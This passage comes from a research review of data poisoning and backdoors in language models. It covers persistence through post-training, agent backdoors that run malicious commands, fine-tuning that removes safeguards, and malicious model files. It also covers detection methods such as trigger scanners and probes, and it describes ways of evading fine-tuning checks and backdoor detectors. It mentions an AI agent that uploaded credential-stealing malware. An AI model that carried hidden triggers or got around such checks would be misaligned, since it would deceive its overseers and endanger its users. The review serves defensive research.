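| 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor in four out of five cases, which supports the original finding. But pirate training usually removed it, and the replicators predict that it would have done so in Hubinger's models too. Distilled reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger's team had found in large models.

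Pirate training was also less effective against the backdoor than it appears in the table. When the replicators trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate style had probably only suppressed it. In some ordinary fine-tuning runs, the backdoor faded and then returned as training continued. The replicators also used higher learning rates than normal for models of this size. They describe the loss of general ability as fairly substantial, though they expect that further training could restore most of it.

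They conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to install than the 2024 paper suggests. The amount of training data they used also suggests this. Their 70-billion-parameter models trained on about 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, which is far more than 250 web documents. Longer training generally made the backdoor more robust. However, the replication isn't exact. The Llama models already had safety training, unlike Hubinger's, and the replicators couldn't tell which optimizer Hubinger's team had used.

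### Poison from the start of pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to an outsider's attack. They scattered poison through the pretraining data, then post-trained the models on clean data, assuming the attacker knew nothing about that stage. The models came in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

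They counted an attack as persistent if the finished model differed measurably from a clean one, which is a fairly low bar. Three of the four attacks passed:

- With the trigger present, some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Without it, their answers were indistinguishable from a clean model's.
- The backdoor for repeating confidential instructions leaked more text than a handcrafted prompt could extract from a clean model, except in the smallest model.
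- The attack without a trigger made models favour the planted product or wrong answer more often, including on questions that weren't in the poison.

The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed. Zhang and colleagues found that the models couldn't reliably comply even before safety training, and often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Post-training had no working backdoor to remove, so the failure isn't evidence that safety training works, and it doesn't contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Souly and colleagues later planted a similar backdoor by fine-tuning a model that could already hold a conversation.

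The gibberish attack survived post-training when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. Out of 100 billion tokens, that is about a million, between two and three times what Souly and colleagues used. For this one harmless-looking behaviour, this is direct evidence that a fairly small amount of poisoned data can survive at least basic post-training. However, the models were undertrained, using only about 5% of the full corpus, and companies now do much more post-training than these models received.

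### Backdoors in command-line agents

Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents in three stages of training on clean data. They fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples of command-line tasks, general instructions and safe answers. They then used DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that software could check.

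The backdoor in the largest model survived this training nearly unchanged. With the company name as the trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective, because the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Unpoisoned models never produced the malicious command.

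The finished agents' results look less alarming if one counts single attempts:

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt | Per-attempt range across three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0–1.7% |
| Company name | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 1.5–25.7% |
| Company name | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 37.2–61.8% |
| Rare characters | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.2–4.0% |

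The first percentage matters to an attacker who needs only one success. The second is the risk a programmer faces on a single request, and for the largest model it is still about one in two.

The share of prompts with at least one success also can't be worked out from the share of attempts that succeed. In the run where the rare characters worked best, 4.0% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 4.0% chance of success, about 73% of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 20.0% did. The successes must have been concentrated on certain prompts, so repeating one request many times helps the attacker less than trying many different requests.

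The results also depended on chance. In three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds, the one-in-32 figure with the company name ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The 1.4% success rate at the lowest dose, 0.0005%, came from a single run, so it calls for caution. Only 0.07% of individual attempts in that run succeeded. The effect is probably real, since the backdoor never fired on the same tasks without the trigger. But a run with 20 times as much poison had a lower success rate, 0.8%, so the exact rates are unreliable.

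Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues have since shown that one can, and that it can make an agent run a dangerous command. But their main results required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents. When they tried 250 documents, in five runs across all three model sizes, the backdoor never activated after any stage of post-training. The finding that a few hundred documents are enough and the finding that a dangerous backdoor persists come from different attacks, so together they don't show that a few hundred documents can create a dangerous backdoor that persists.

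The result depended heavily on the form of the poison. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as an ordinary fact led to the 92.7% figure, while mock conversations that demonstrated the behaviour led to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a learned pattern of response but don't correct false information the model has learned. The earlier study by Zhang and colleagues used mock conversations, so it may understate how well pretraining poison can persist.

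The evidence also has limits in the other direction. The poison went into the corpus unfiltered, the planted behaviour was one fixed command, and post-training was light by commercial standards. Many developers also add a stage of carefully chosen text between pretraining and post-training, as the K2 Team did, and that stage's effect on a backdoor is unknown.

### When fine-tuning removes most of a backdoor

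Zhan and colleagues got a more reassuring result for a different attack, in which a developer unknowingly builds an agent from someone else's backdoored model. They fine-tuned a backdoor into three of Alibaba's open coding models, so that a certain comment in a code file made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. The attack worked on all 100 test prompts, with one attempt at each. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, the success rate fell to 8% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for the one with 7 billion and 7% for the one with 30 billion.

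Reinforcement learning then barely changed the rates, which were 7%, 20% and 8% afterward. A plausible reason is that it rewards the agent for completing tasks, and if the trigger never appears in those tasks, the backdoor doesn't reduce the agent's reward. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 prompts, that increase could easily be due to chance.

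A fall in the success rate from 100% to 20% is a real improvement, but one success in five may still be enough for an attacker. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who prepares the model for later training can keep the rate much higher. In a version of the 7-billion-parameter model built to resist fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

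The results for the largest model deserve less weight. The share of problems it solved on a standard software benchmark fell from 33.7% to 6.7% after the researchers planted the backdoor, so a developer who tested the download would have noticed that something was badly wrong.

### Poison that doesn't contain the backdoor

In all these attacks, the training data contains the trigger and the planted behaviour. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed in *Winter Soldier* that this isn't necessary, by teaching models a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training data. They constructed other text, chosen so that training on it would push the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret. They call this indirect data poisoning. Their purpose was defensive, since the owner of a dataset could use such a secret to find out whether someone had trained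 a model on it.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models from scratch with 0.003% of the tokens poisoned. They then gave each model a secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among its 20 most likely predictions. This was true of 20% of the tokens for a model with 135 million parameters, 80% for one with 360 million and 100% for one with 1.4 billion. By chance, it would happen about 0.04% of the time.

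Further training on a billion clean tokens didn't change any of these figures. But the clean text came from the same source as the pretraining data, so this is a weak test of whether the secrets would survive other kinds of training, such as training as an assistant. The secrets were also random strings of tokens, and a model that ranks the right token in its top 20 may never write it.

For now, the poison is easy to catch because it looks like nonsense. In an earlier version of their paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) reported that a standard quality classifier marked every sample of it as low quality. If someone wrote fluent poison of this kind, a developer who learned the trigger could search the training set for it and find nothing.

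### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Several of these experiments compared models of different sizes, with conflicting results. Part of the conflict comes from confusing whether larger models learn a backdoor more easily with whether they retain it better.

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models learn backdoors more readily. Bouaziz and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to the same rate of poisoning. Zhang and colleagues found the same for attacks that leak confidential instructions, but not for their other attacks. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text with the same amount of poisoned data, and the backdoor's success rate rose steeply with size. They couldn't tell whether the larger models had learned the backdoor better or retained it better, because it barely showed before fine-tuning.

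Studying retention alone requires backdoors that start out equally strong, and results conflict on whether larger models retain them better. Hubinger's team found that large models retained their backdoors much better than small ones. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* offers weak evidence for the reverse, since its most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, although some other groups' small models lost theirs easily. The replicators point out that Hubinger's team compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while they used fine-tuning, so both findings might be right. Zhan and colleagues found no trend. In Graf and colleagues' study of brand preferences, the larger models lost more of the effect, but that attack had no trigger.

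Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. That may be true, but K2-Horizon has more than 90 times as many parameters as their largest model, and the conflicting results on retention make it hard to extrapolate that far. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which developers would plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs at several poison rates and check which ones still work in the finished model.

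## How exposed are fine-tuning and shared models?

An attacker who can reach a model after pretraining usually needs less poisoned data. In several experiments, 10 to 100 examples were enough to change a fine-tuned model's behaviour, similar to the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for GPT-3.5-turbo. There is also less clean training afterwards to weaken the change. Gaining access is the harder part, and the difficulty varies a lot between a public instruction dataset, a pool of paid labellers, a company's fine-tuning service and a website where anyone can upload a model.

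### Instruction data from strangers

Developers fine-tune models partly on instructions and answers from strangers. Wan, Wallace and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) that academic projects have invited anyone to contribute, and that OpenAI has used prompts from its customers.

They tested what a hostile contributor could do to Tk-Instruct, a family of open models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training data covered ten tasks in which the model judges whether a text is positive or toxic, and they added poisoned examples to five of them. Each poisoned example mentioned a chosen name, to make the model treat any text containing that name as positive. They then put the name into negative texts from 13 tasks the model had never seen. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model called 92.8%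 of those texts positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts didn't fall.

Those poisoned examples had wrong labels, which a reviewer could spot. When Wan and colleagues used only correctly labelled poisoned examples, 100 of them caused errors on 55.6% of the texts and 400 caused errors on 77.6%.

A more ambitious version of the attack was meant to make the model fail on every kind of task whenever the name appeared. This required poisoning many datasets. Placing 756 poisoned examples in two training tasks did hardly any damage, but spreading the same number over 36 tasks cut scores on new tasks by more than 40 points. Someone who controls one dataset among hundreds would probably struggle to do this. Larger models were more vulnerable to the sentiment attack but somewhat less vulnerable to this one.

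Wan and colleagues also tried discarding the examples that the model predicted least well. When they scored the examples with a model that had gone through the data twice, discarding 6.3% of the data removed half the poison. The retrained model made the planted error 35.2% of the time, and its ordinary accuracy was 3 points lower. With a model that had gone through the data six times, they would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half the poison, because that model had learned the poison too.

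Much of this work is on classification, but Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested free writing in *PoisonForge*. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to mention a particular place, year, animal or person whenever someone asked for a certain kind of text, such as a poem. They describe this as an attack without a trigger, though the request for that kind of text acts as one.

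With the best of 16 settings chosen for each model, 11 of the 12 models included the planted item in more than 70% of poems. The average across all settings was 38.8%. The item also appeared in about 0.5% of answers on other tasks. An attacker could use this method for product placement or subtle propaganda. But mentioning Guatemala in a poem is easy to learn, and we can't tell from these results whether ten examples could teach a coding assistant to leave out Marlowe Freight's security checks.

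### Human feedback

When developers train on human judgements, a labeller usually sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest labeller who adds a trigger to harmful requests and always votes for the more harmful answer, hoping the finished model will comply with any request that contains the trigger. They simulated the attack using a public Anthropic dataset and the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

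Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the backdoor reached the finished language model only when the attacker poisoned around 5%, or roughly 2,100 conversations, which Rando and Tramèr call "likely impractical". A single labeller would rarely produce 5% of the data, though a contractor that supplied much of it could.

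One reason for the gap is that the labeller never writes the answers, so during reinforcement learning the language model has to produce a harmful answer itself before the corrupted reward model can reward it. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates bad labels because honest labellers often disagree. The attacker did better with a narrower goal, as poisoning 3% was enough for a backdoor that worked mainly on requests about murder.

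The experiment made the attack somewhat easier by omitting quality checks and using the same prompts in both stages. It also provides slight evidence that the number of poisoned examples isn't all that matters. Two passes through the data at a 3% poisoning rate expose the model to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, yet they produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr take this to mean that the rate matters more. I don't think the result settles much, because seeing one example twice is different from seeing two examples, and they didn't vary the size of the dataset.

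### Customers who remove the safeguards

Some companies will train a private copy of a model on examples that a customer uploads. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They then sent it 330 new requests that broke the developers' usage policies. The share of answers with the worst harm rating rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the same number of examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%.

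Ten harmless examples that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put obedience first were enough to raise the rate to 87.3%. Ordinary customers can also weaken the safeguards by accident. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst rating to 31.8% of the harmful requests, up from 5.5%.

Larger models may lose their safeguards faster. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. They ran three experiments:

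- Answers to dangerous questions, mixed in with passages from books, to imitate a customer who wants to remove the safeguards.
- Hostile answers about Joe Biden, mixed in with the same passages, to imitate a company that has chosen its training articles carelessly.
- The code backdoor from the "sleeper agents" experiment, with the dates moved forward a year, to imitate an attacker who posts poisoned text online.

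The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 for how fully it showed the bad behaviour, and measured how much fine-tuning had raised that score. Larger models learned more from the dangerous answers and the political ones, though the effect was moderate. If the regression uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on the dangerous questions. Larger models also tended to learn more from the code backdoor, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data).

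One of the eight model families, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite pattern, with its larger versions learning less. Leaving it out made the backdoor trend significant as well, but an exception that large is a good reason for caution. In other fine-tuning studies, Sun and colleagues found no consistent effect of size, and Rando and Tramèr's two models needed about the same share of poisoned data. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is therefore strongest for customers removing safeguards and weaker for backdoors.

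### Jailbreakers under another name

Bowen and colleagues call all three of their experiments data poisoning, and on a broad definition they are right, because someone has added training data that makes the model behave badly. But the political case has no attacker, and in the dangerous-questions case the attacker is the customer, who knows what is in the data and wants the result. Qi and colleagues say openly that their attackers "aim to jailbreak aligned LLMs".

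That customer is much more like a jailbreaker than like someone who plants web pages. The customer wants answers that the developer forbids, and the people at risk are the developer and anyone the customer goes on to harm. Other customers' copies of the model don't change. The programmers at Marlowe Freight, by contrast, would unknowingly be using a model that somebody else had tampered with. If a customer strips a model's safeguards and then passes it off to others as the original, that becomes a supply-chain attack.

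This affects the paper counts. CryptoAILab's reading list had 4.2 papers on prompt-level attacks for each one on poisoning or backdoors. If 30 of its 178 poisoning and backdoor papers were really about customers removing safeguards, moving them to the prompt-level category would raise the ratio to 5.3 to 1. The 30 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have counted. Including such papers under poisoning therefore makes it look less neglected than it was, at least if the concern is hidden sabotage by outsiders. Some papers don't fit neatly in either category, such as Bowen and colleagues', in which only one of three experiments involves a backdoor.

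People who want a model without safeguards can also download one. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models that their uploaders had labelled as uncensored or similar, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Attacks on fine-tuning services therefore matter mainly for models whose weights aren't public.

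### Malicious files and learned backdoors

Security companies often report "backdoored" models on Hugging Face, but they nearly always mean malicious code in the model file rather than a backdoor in the weights. Some model files use pickle, a format for saving Python objects that can also contain code that runs when the file is loaded. An attacker can use this to take over the machine before the model produces any output, regardless of the model's quality.

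*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a 2024 report by the software security company JFrog, described roughly 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. JFrog thought that most such payloads came from researchers or bounty hunters showing that the attack was possible. But at least one model tried to give a stranger control of any computer that loaded it. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two more malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed, partly because the files used an unusual compression format.

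In November 2026, an AI agent uploaded fake models that stole passwords and keys (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The agent tested the first model on its own machine and published its own credentials as a result. The second model contained no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day. JFrog, which discovered the attacks, found no sign of a real victim.

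That same week, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had 2,428 downloads in total. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a model several times. These attacks used the chat template, a small program stored with the model that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. One uploader hid a Windows program at the end of the model file, then changed the template so that the model would ask users to run a command that unpacked the program. In another uploader's models, a certain phrase in the user's message made the template insert a fake instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

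The second of these closely resembles a backdoor, because it stays dormant until a trigger appears. But the attack is in the template, not the weights, so replacing the template removes it completely. That makes it closer to a prompt injection bundled with the model.

None of these incidents involved a backdoor learned in the weights, and nobody seems to have publicly documented a real attacker planting one in a shared model. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because scanners that search files for harmful code would not detect a learned backdoor. But attackers would probably prefer malicious code, which works as soon as the victim loads the file. A learned backdoor takes more skill and computing power, and Zhan and colleagues found that a user's own fine-tuning can remove most of it. An attacker with a specific long-term target might still think it worth the effort.

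### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up unwanted traits from training data that another model wrote, even when the data seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the basic experiment:

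1. Researchers tell a model, the "teacher", that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to cats.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of these sequences.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often the answer is a cat.

The student sometimes shows a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which the student writes "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" rather than just naming the animal.

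*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model. This suggests that the numbers contain no message that another reader could decode. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* finds that the instruction to love cats acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. Bouaziz and colleagues' indirect poisoning is related, because its training text also moves the weights towards a behaviour that the text never mentions.

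Subliminal learning matters because developers such as the K2 Team now train on enormous amounts of model-written text. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), backdoors can also pass from teacher to student through subliminal learning. A company that uses one model to write training data for another copy of the same base model might pass on a backdoor, or perhaps a secret loyalty, even if it checks every line. An outsider could attempt something similar by fine-tuning a popular open model, having it write a harmless-looking dataset, and waiting for someone to train the same open model on it.

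This may not be so easy. A new model trained from scratch doesn't share a starting point with the one that wrote its data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also ties the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, which would make it less of a worry for full training runs. And a student that keeps naming owls may have picked up the concept of owls without the teacher's liking for them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that earlier experiments couldn't distinguish the two. A model that acquired only the concept of a certain politician would be much less dangerous than one that acquired loyalty to that politician.

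However, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the attack that works across different models and survives 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example.

### What services and hubs check

A fine-tuning service can check a customer's examples before training and test the tuned model afterwards. In 2023 the checks on data were poor. OpenAI's service accepted 100 openly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues, and its public moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests in them. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when asked to judge them, so better filters were already possible. No filter the researchers tried caught the ten examples about obedience. Adding 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful examples helped more, reducing the rate of worst-rated answers from 91.8% to 23%.

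By 2024 OpenAI was also testing some fine-tuned models, and it disabled the copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that Bowen and colleagues had trained on dangerous answers. The researchers got past these checks by writing the harmful 2% of their data in the style of a known jailbreak. GPT-4o had refused 94% of harmful requests made with that jailbreak, and after fine-tuning it refused 4%. One of the researchers came up with the attack in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

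Tests of the tuned model can also miss a change that a customer has hidden behind a backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply only when a trigger followed the request. It gave the worst-rated kind of answer to 4.2% of requests without the trigger, close to the original model's rate, and to 63.3% of requests with it.

It's unclear how well the services of late 2026 would withstand these attacks. The published attacks are two or three years old, so providers have had time to respond, and outsiders can see little of how the services work. OpenAI doesn't even give details of its fine-tuning procedure, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

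Hugging Face, which hosts shared models, scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change and warns users about unsafe files, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Its documentation from July 2026 also lists separate scans for dangerous pickle files and exposed passwords or keys. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, the security companies JFrog and Protect AI also scan model files, and the site displays JFrog's results. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyses suspicious files, announced that it would also work with Hugging Face. Hugging Face also developed safetensors, a file format that stores weights without executable code.

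These measures catch a good deal, but in 2024 JFrog noted that users could still download files marked as unsafe. The pickle scanner checked for a list of known dangerous functions, so attackers could use others. Hugging Face seems to act quickly once somebody reports a problem. It removed the two models ReversingLabs reported within 24 hours and updated the scanner. It also disabled the five models from Düzgün's scan, although Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

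All of these scanners look for harmful code or exposed secrets in files. Checking for learned backdoors would mean running the site's more than three million models and looking for bad behaviour without knowing the trigger.

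## Can poisoned data and backdoored models be detected?

Current methods catch many of the backdoors that researchers plant to test them, but those backdoors are often conspicuous. There is much weaker evidence that these methods catch poisoned data that reads like ordinary text, or attacks by people who have studied the detector.

Souly and colleagues nevertheless think that defenders have an advantage, and Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" in its account of their study. The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model, and the defender can adopt better inspection methods as they appear. With jailbreaks the order is reversed, because the developer releases a defended model and the attacker then tries prompts until one works. The argument is sound, but moving second only helps if the defender's inspection can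 detect the poisoned data or the backdoor.

### Filtering data and tracing its origin

A filter scores each document before training and discards the suspicious ones. In the Marlowe Freight example, the attacker hid 300 documents among a billion. Someone who read a random million of them would have about a 26% chance of seeing even one poisoned document, so the screening has to be automated. A developer with a billion documents can lose a million innocent ones without much harm, so the filter can be imprecise, but it has to remove nearly all the poison. If the attack needs 300 documents in the final training set, the attacker must plant 3,000 when the filter removes 90% of the poison and 30,000 when it removes 99%. Planting 30,000 is harder but still possible.

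Filters work well when the poison has obvious features. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that a language model judge and a check for unusual word frequencies both stop standard attacks on fine-tuning data. Neither stopped their subtler attack, even when the judge had a full description of it. However, most of their datasets contained only poisoned examples, and the effect depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. So their result doesn't show that a few hundred such examples could get through a filter and still work.

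Tracing origins means recording where each document came from, when the developer collected it and whether anyone has changed it since. This makes tampering by insiders harder and lets a developer remove everything from a source that later looks suspect. But it gives little evidence of whether the original author was honest, and a comment planted on a reputable site would be recorded as coming from a trusted source. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security, lists verifying the origin of data at scale as an open research problem.

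### Rewriting documents before training

A developer can have another model rewrite all the training documents, hoping to remove triggers and harmful content without having to identify which documents are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt tested a version of this on fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026). For each training example, their software finds similar examples in a collection known to be harmless and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. They tried it on five kinds of backdoor that switch off refusals, in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

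| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate | Total time in one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | Before training | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | Before training | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW, which makes a model's layers more consistent | During training | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words | While the model answers | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

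Rewriting the training data beat the other defences on average and didn't reduce the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks. It also helped against poison without a trigger. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 72.0% of harmful requests after training on data that was 2% harmful, compared with 33.4% when Halloran and Bhatt's method had rewritten the data first. Simple paraphrasing didn't help that model.

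An attack success rate of 30.7% is still high, and the tests probably overstate how well the method works. A backdoor that switches off refusals needs training examples with harmful answers, which a rewriter can recognise as harmful. It would find much less to correct in a false statement written in polite prose. Rewriting pretraining data would also be expensive, because the rewriter would have to produce trillions of tokens. But some developers already pay for synthetic text on that scale, so they could perhaps add a safety instruction to their existing rewriting.

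### Further training on clean data

Post-training on clean data requires nothing extra from a developer, but its effect on backdoors varies, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it has worked. The TrojAI teams had the same difficulty with methods designed specifically to remove backdoors.

Latent adversarial training is a more targeted approach. The trainer pushes the model towards bad behaviour by altering its internal activity, rather than by finding a prompt that sets the behaviour off, and then trains it to behave well anyway. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. The trainer still needs some idea of what bad behaviour to push towards, which is easier to specify for harmful answers than for a missing security check.

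### Searching a finished model for its trigger

People who download a model usually can't see its training data, so they have to examine the model. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find backdoors this way. The organisers fine-tuned five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on human-feedback data that was 25% poisoned. Each copy refused harmful requests unless a secret string followed them. Contestants received the models, the training data without the triggers, and a reward model that scored how harmful an answer was. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers most harmful.

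Twelve teams sent in valid entries. One team found one of the five triggers exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. The two best entries came close to the planted triggers in overall harmfulness, but four of the twelve did about as well as random strings or worse.

The contestants had a lot of help. They knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and the organisers gave hints about the triggers' form. The top two teams also compared the five models to find tokens whose internal representations differed unusually much between them, since training on a trigger had shifted the representations of its tokens. Rando and colleagues note that a real defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model, each poisoned differently.

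For one model, the winning team also found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. This string was in effect an ordinary jailbreak, so finding a string that breaks a model does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the suspect model:

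1. It gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data. Backdoored models tended to reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.
2. It looks for short strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
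4. It tests the best ten candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

Partial versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce one fixed sentence and 5 of 6 backdoored to produce insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is probably the best published result for scanning downloaded models, and a website that shares models could plausibly run the scanner.

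However, the scanner was tested on only 13 clean models. Zero false alarms in 13 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%, and even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms for every million clean models scanned. The last step also used a different test for each backdoor, one for repeated answers and one for insecure code. To catch the Marlowe backdoor, the scanner would need a test for missing access checks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one layer among several and says it works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs.

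The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned nearly all their test models by fine-tuning, which exposes a model to the poison in a much more concentrated form than 300 pages scattered through pretraining. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for such memorisation in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence.

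Their alternative compares the suspect model with a clean one. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. Since the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model shouldn't learn the backdoor. The largest differences should point to subjects related to the trigger, even if nobody has guessed what it is. One test backdoor was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a series of novels. Out of 518 groups of test prompts, the group about those novels showed the largest difference.

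This suits meaningful triggers better than arbitrary strings, which have no related subjects to test. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they deliberately placed a few groups of prompts near the triggers. They also tried to train the backdoor to evade detection and concluded that this ruins the backdoor, which seems too strong. In one attempt, the backdoor still fired on 48% of the prompts meant to trigger it, while the group about the novels fell from 1st to 31st place. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed that group, and an attacker who needs only one success might accept a backdoor that works about half the time.

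Other results suggest similar caution. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that attackers could evade detectors by training the backdoor unusually hard or unusually lightly, which cut one detector's accuracy on one dataset from 100% to 0%. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the easier task of finding what situation triggers a bad behaviour they already knew about. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

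### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe monitors the model's internal activity on each request and flags requests on which the model is about to misbehave, without searching for the trigger. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 follow-up to the "sleeper agents" experiment, describes a very simple one. The researchers gave the model a question such as whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its internal activity each time. They took the difference between the two recordings as a direction, then measured how far each new prompt moved the model's internal activity along it.

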